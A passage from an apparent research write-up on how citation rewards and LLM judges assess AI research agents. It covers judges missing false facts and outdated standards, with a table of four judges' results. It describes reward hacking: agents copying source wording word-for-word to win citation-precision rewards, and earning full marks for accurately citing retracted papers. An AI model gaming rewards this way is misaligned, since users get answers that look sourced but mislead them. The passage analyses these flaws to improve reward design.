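DeepRubric's instructions let the judge call a claim fully supported when the passage backs most of the information in it, so a sentence with one wrong number might still get full marks. The instructions also describe full support as wording that is almost identical to the source, which rewards copying. Shao and colleagues give word-for-word copying as an example of how an agent could exploit a reward for citation precision. Criteria can be added to their rubrics during training to penalize habits like this.

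A passage can also be relevant without justifying the claim. For example, a study may find that coffee drinkers live longer, while the answer cites it for the claim that coffee *makes* people live longer. AI judges that check citations do accept claims their passages don't warrant, according to work by Qian and colleagues that Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) cite in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*

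The judge that applies the rubric misses errors too. Zhu and colleagues replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible false ones. In 46 cases, or about 6%, the original did not get a higher reward than the altered version. With rubrics that a model wrote after a simple search on the question, this happened in 99 cases.

Shah and colleagues tested a different kind of mistake, which is citing a document that a newer one has replaced. They used internet technical standards, whose publisher records every replacement. One standard on mobile networks, for instance, came out in July 2011, and a new version replaced it a month later. The researchers gave four AI judges the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, along with an answer that cited the old one.

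In some conditions the judges also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed some old documents as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught:

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Same line, labeled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
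|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The judges seem to have trusted the record because it looked official. Gemini caught 18 outdated citations when the information came from an "unverified note" but only one when the same information came from a record. Trusting the record was reasonable, since nothing suggested that it was incomplete, and with a correct record the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. But the warning also raised GPT-5.5's false alarms from zero to eight on 48 older documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

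The citation rewards in DeepRubric and DR Tulu don't test whether a newer document has replaced a cited source. Their judges receive the passages that the answer cites, which usually aren't enough to detect a replacement.

### Accurate citations of bad sources

Even a checker that perfectly judged whether sources support claims would accept an accurate citation of a bad source. An agent could earn the full reward for citing Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper to support the claim that vaccines cause autism, as long as it had retrieved the paper and described it correctly.

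DeepRubric's training probably did little to teach the agent to avoid such sources. During training, the agent searched only a copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers, so it had no practice at rejecting unreliable websites.

A reward could also be based on the quality of the evidence. Shao and colleagues tested agents on 47 questions about disease-causing genetic variants, written with medical experts. One score measured whether the cited evidence was of the kind the question required, such as laboratory tests on patients' cells. They used this score only for evaluation, but a developer could turn it into a reward. Such criteria would be harder to write for everyday questions, where the user rarely says what kind of evidence would count.

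### Jargon has no source to look up

A reward that checks sources can test citations and some technical details, such as numbers and dates, but it has nothing to check needless jargon against. A sentence about "base excision repair" can be true, well sourced and no help to the reader. Whether the term explains anything depends on the question and on what the reader already knows, so the judge still has to assess the answer's quality. Retraining reward models on counterexamples and warning AI judges about authority cues address jargon more directly, though both may also lead to penalties for technical terms that belong in the answer.

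Source checking could make answers more technical. Many of the sources in DeepRubric's training were scientific papers, and an agent that keeps a paper's wording is more likely to get full marks for support than one that restates the finding in plain words. Researchers could test this by counting technical terms in an agent's answers before and after training, with and without the citation reward.
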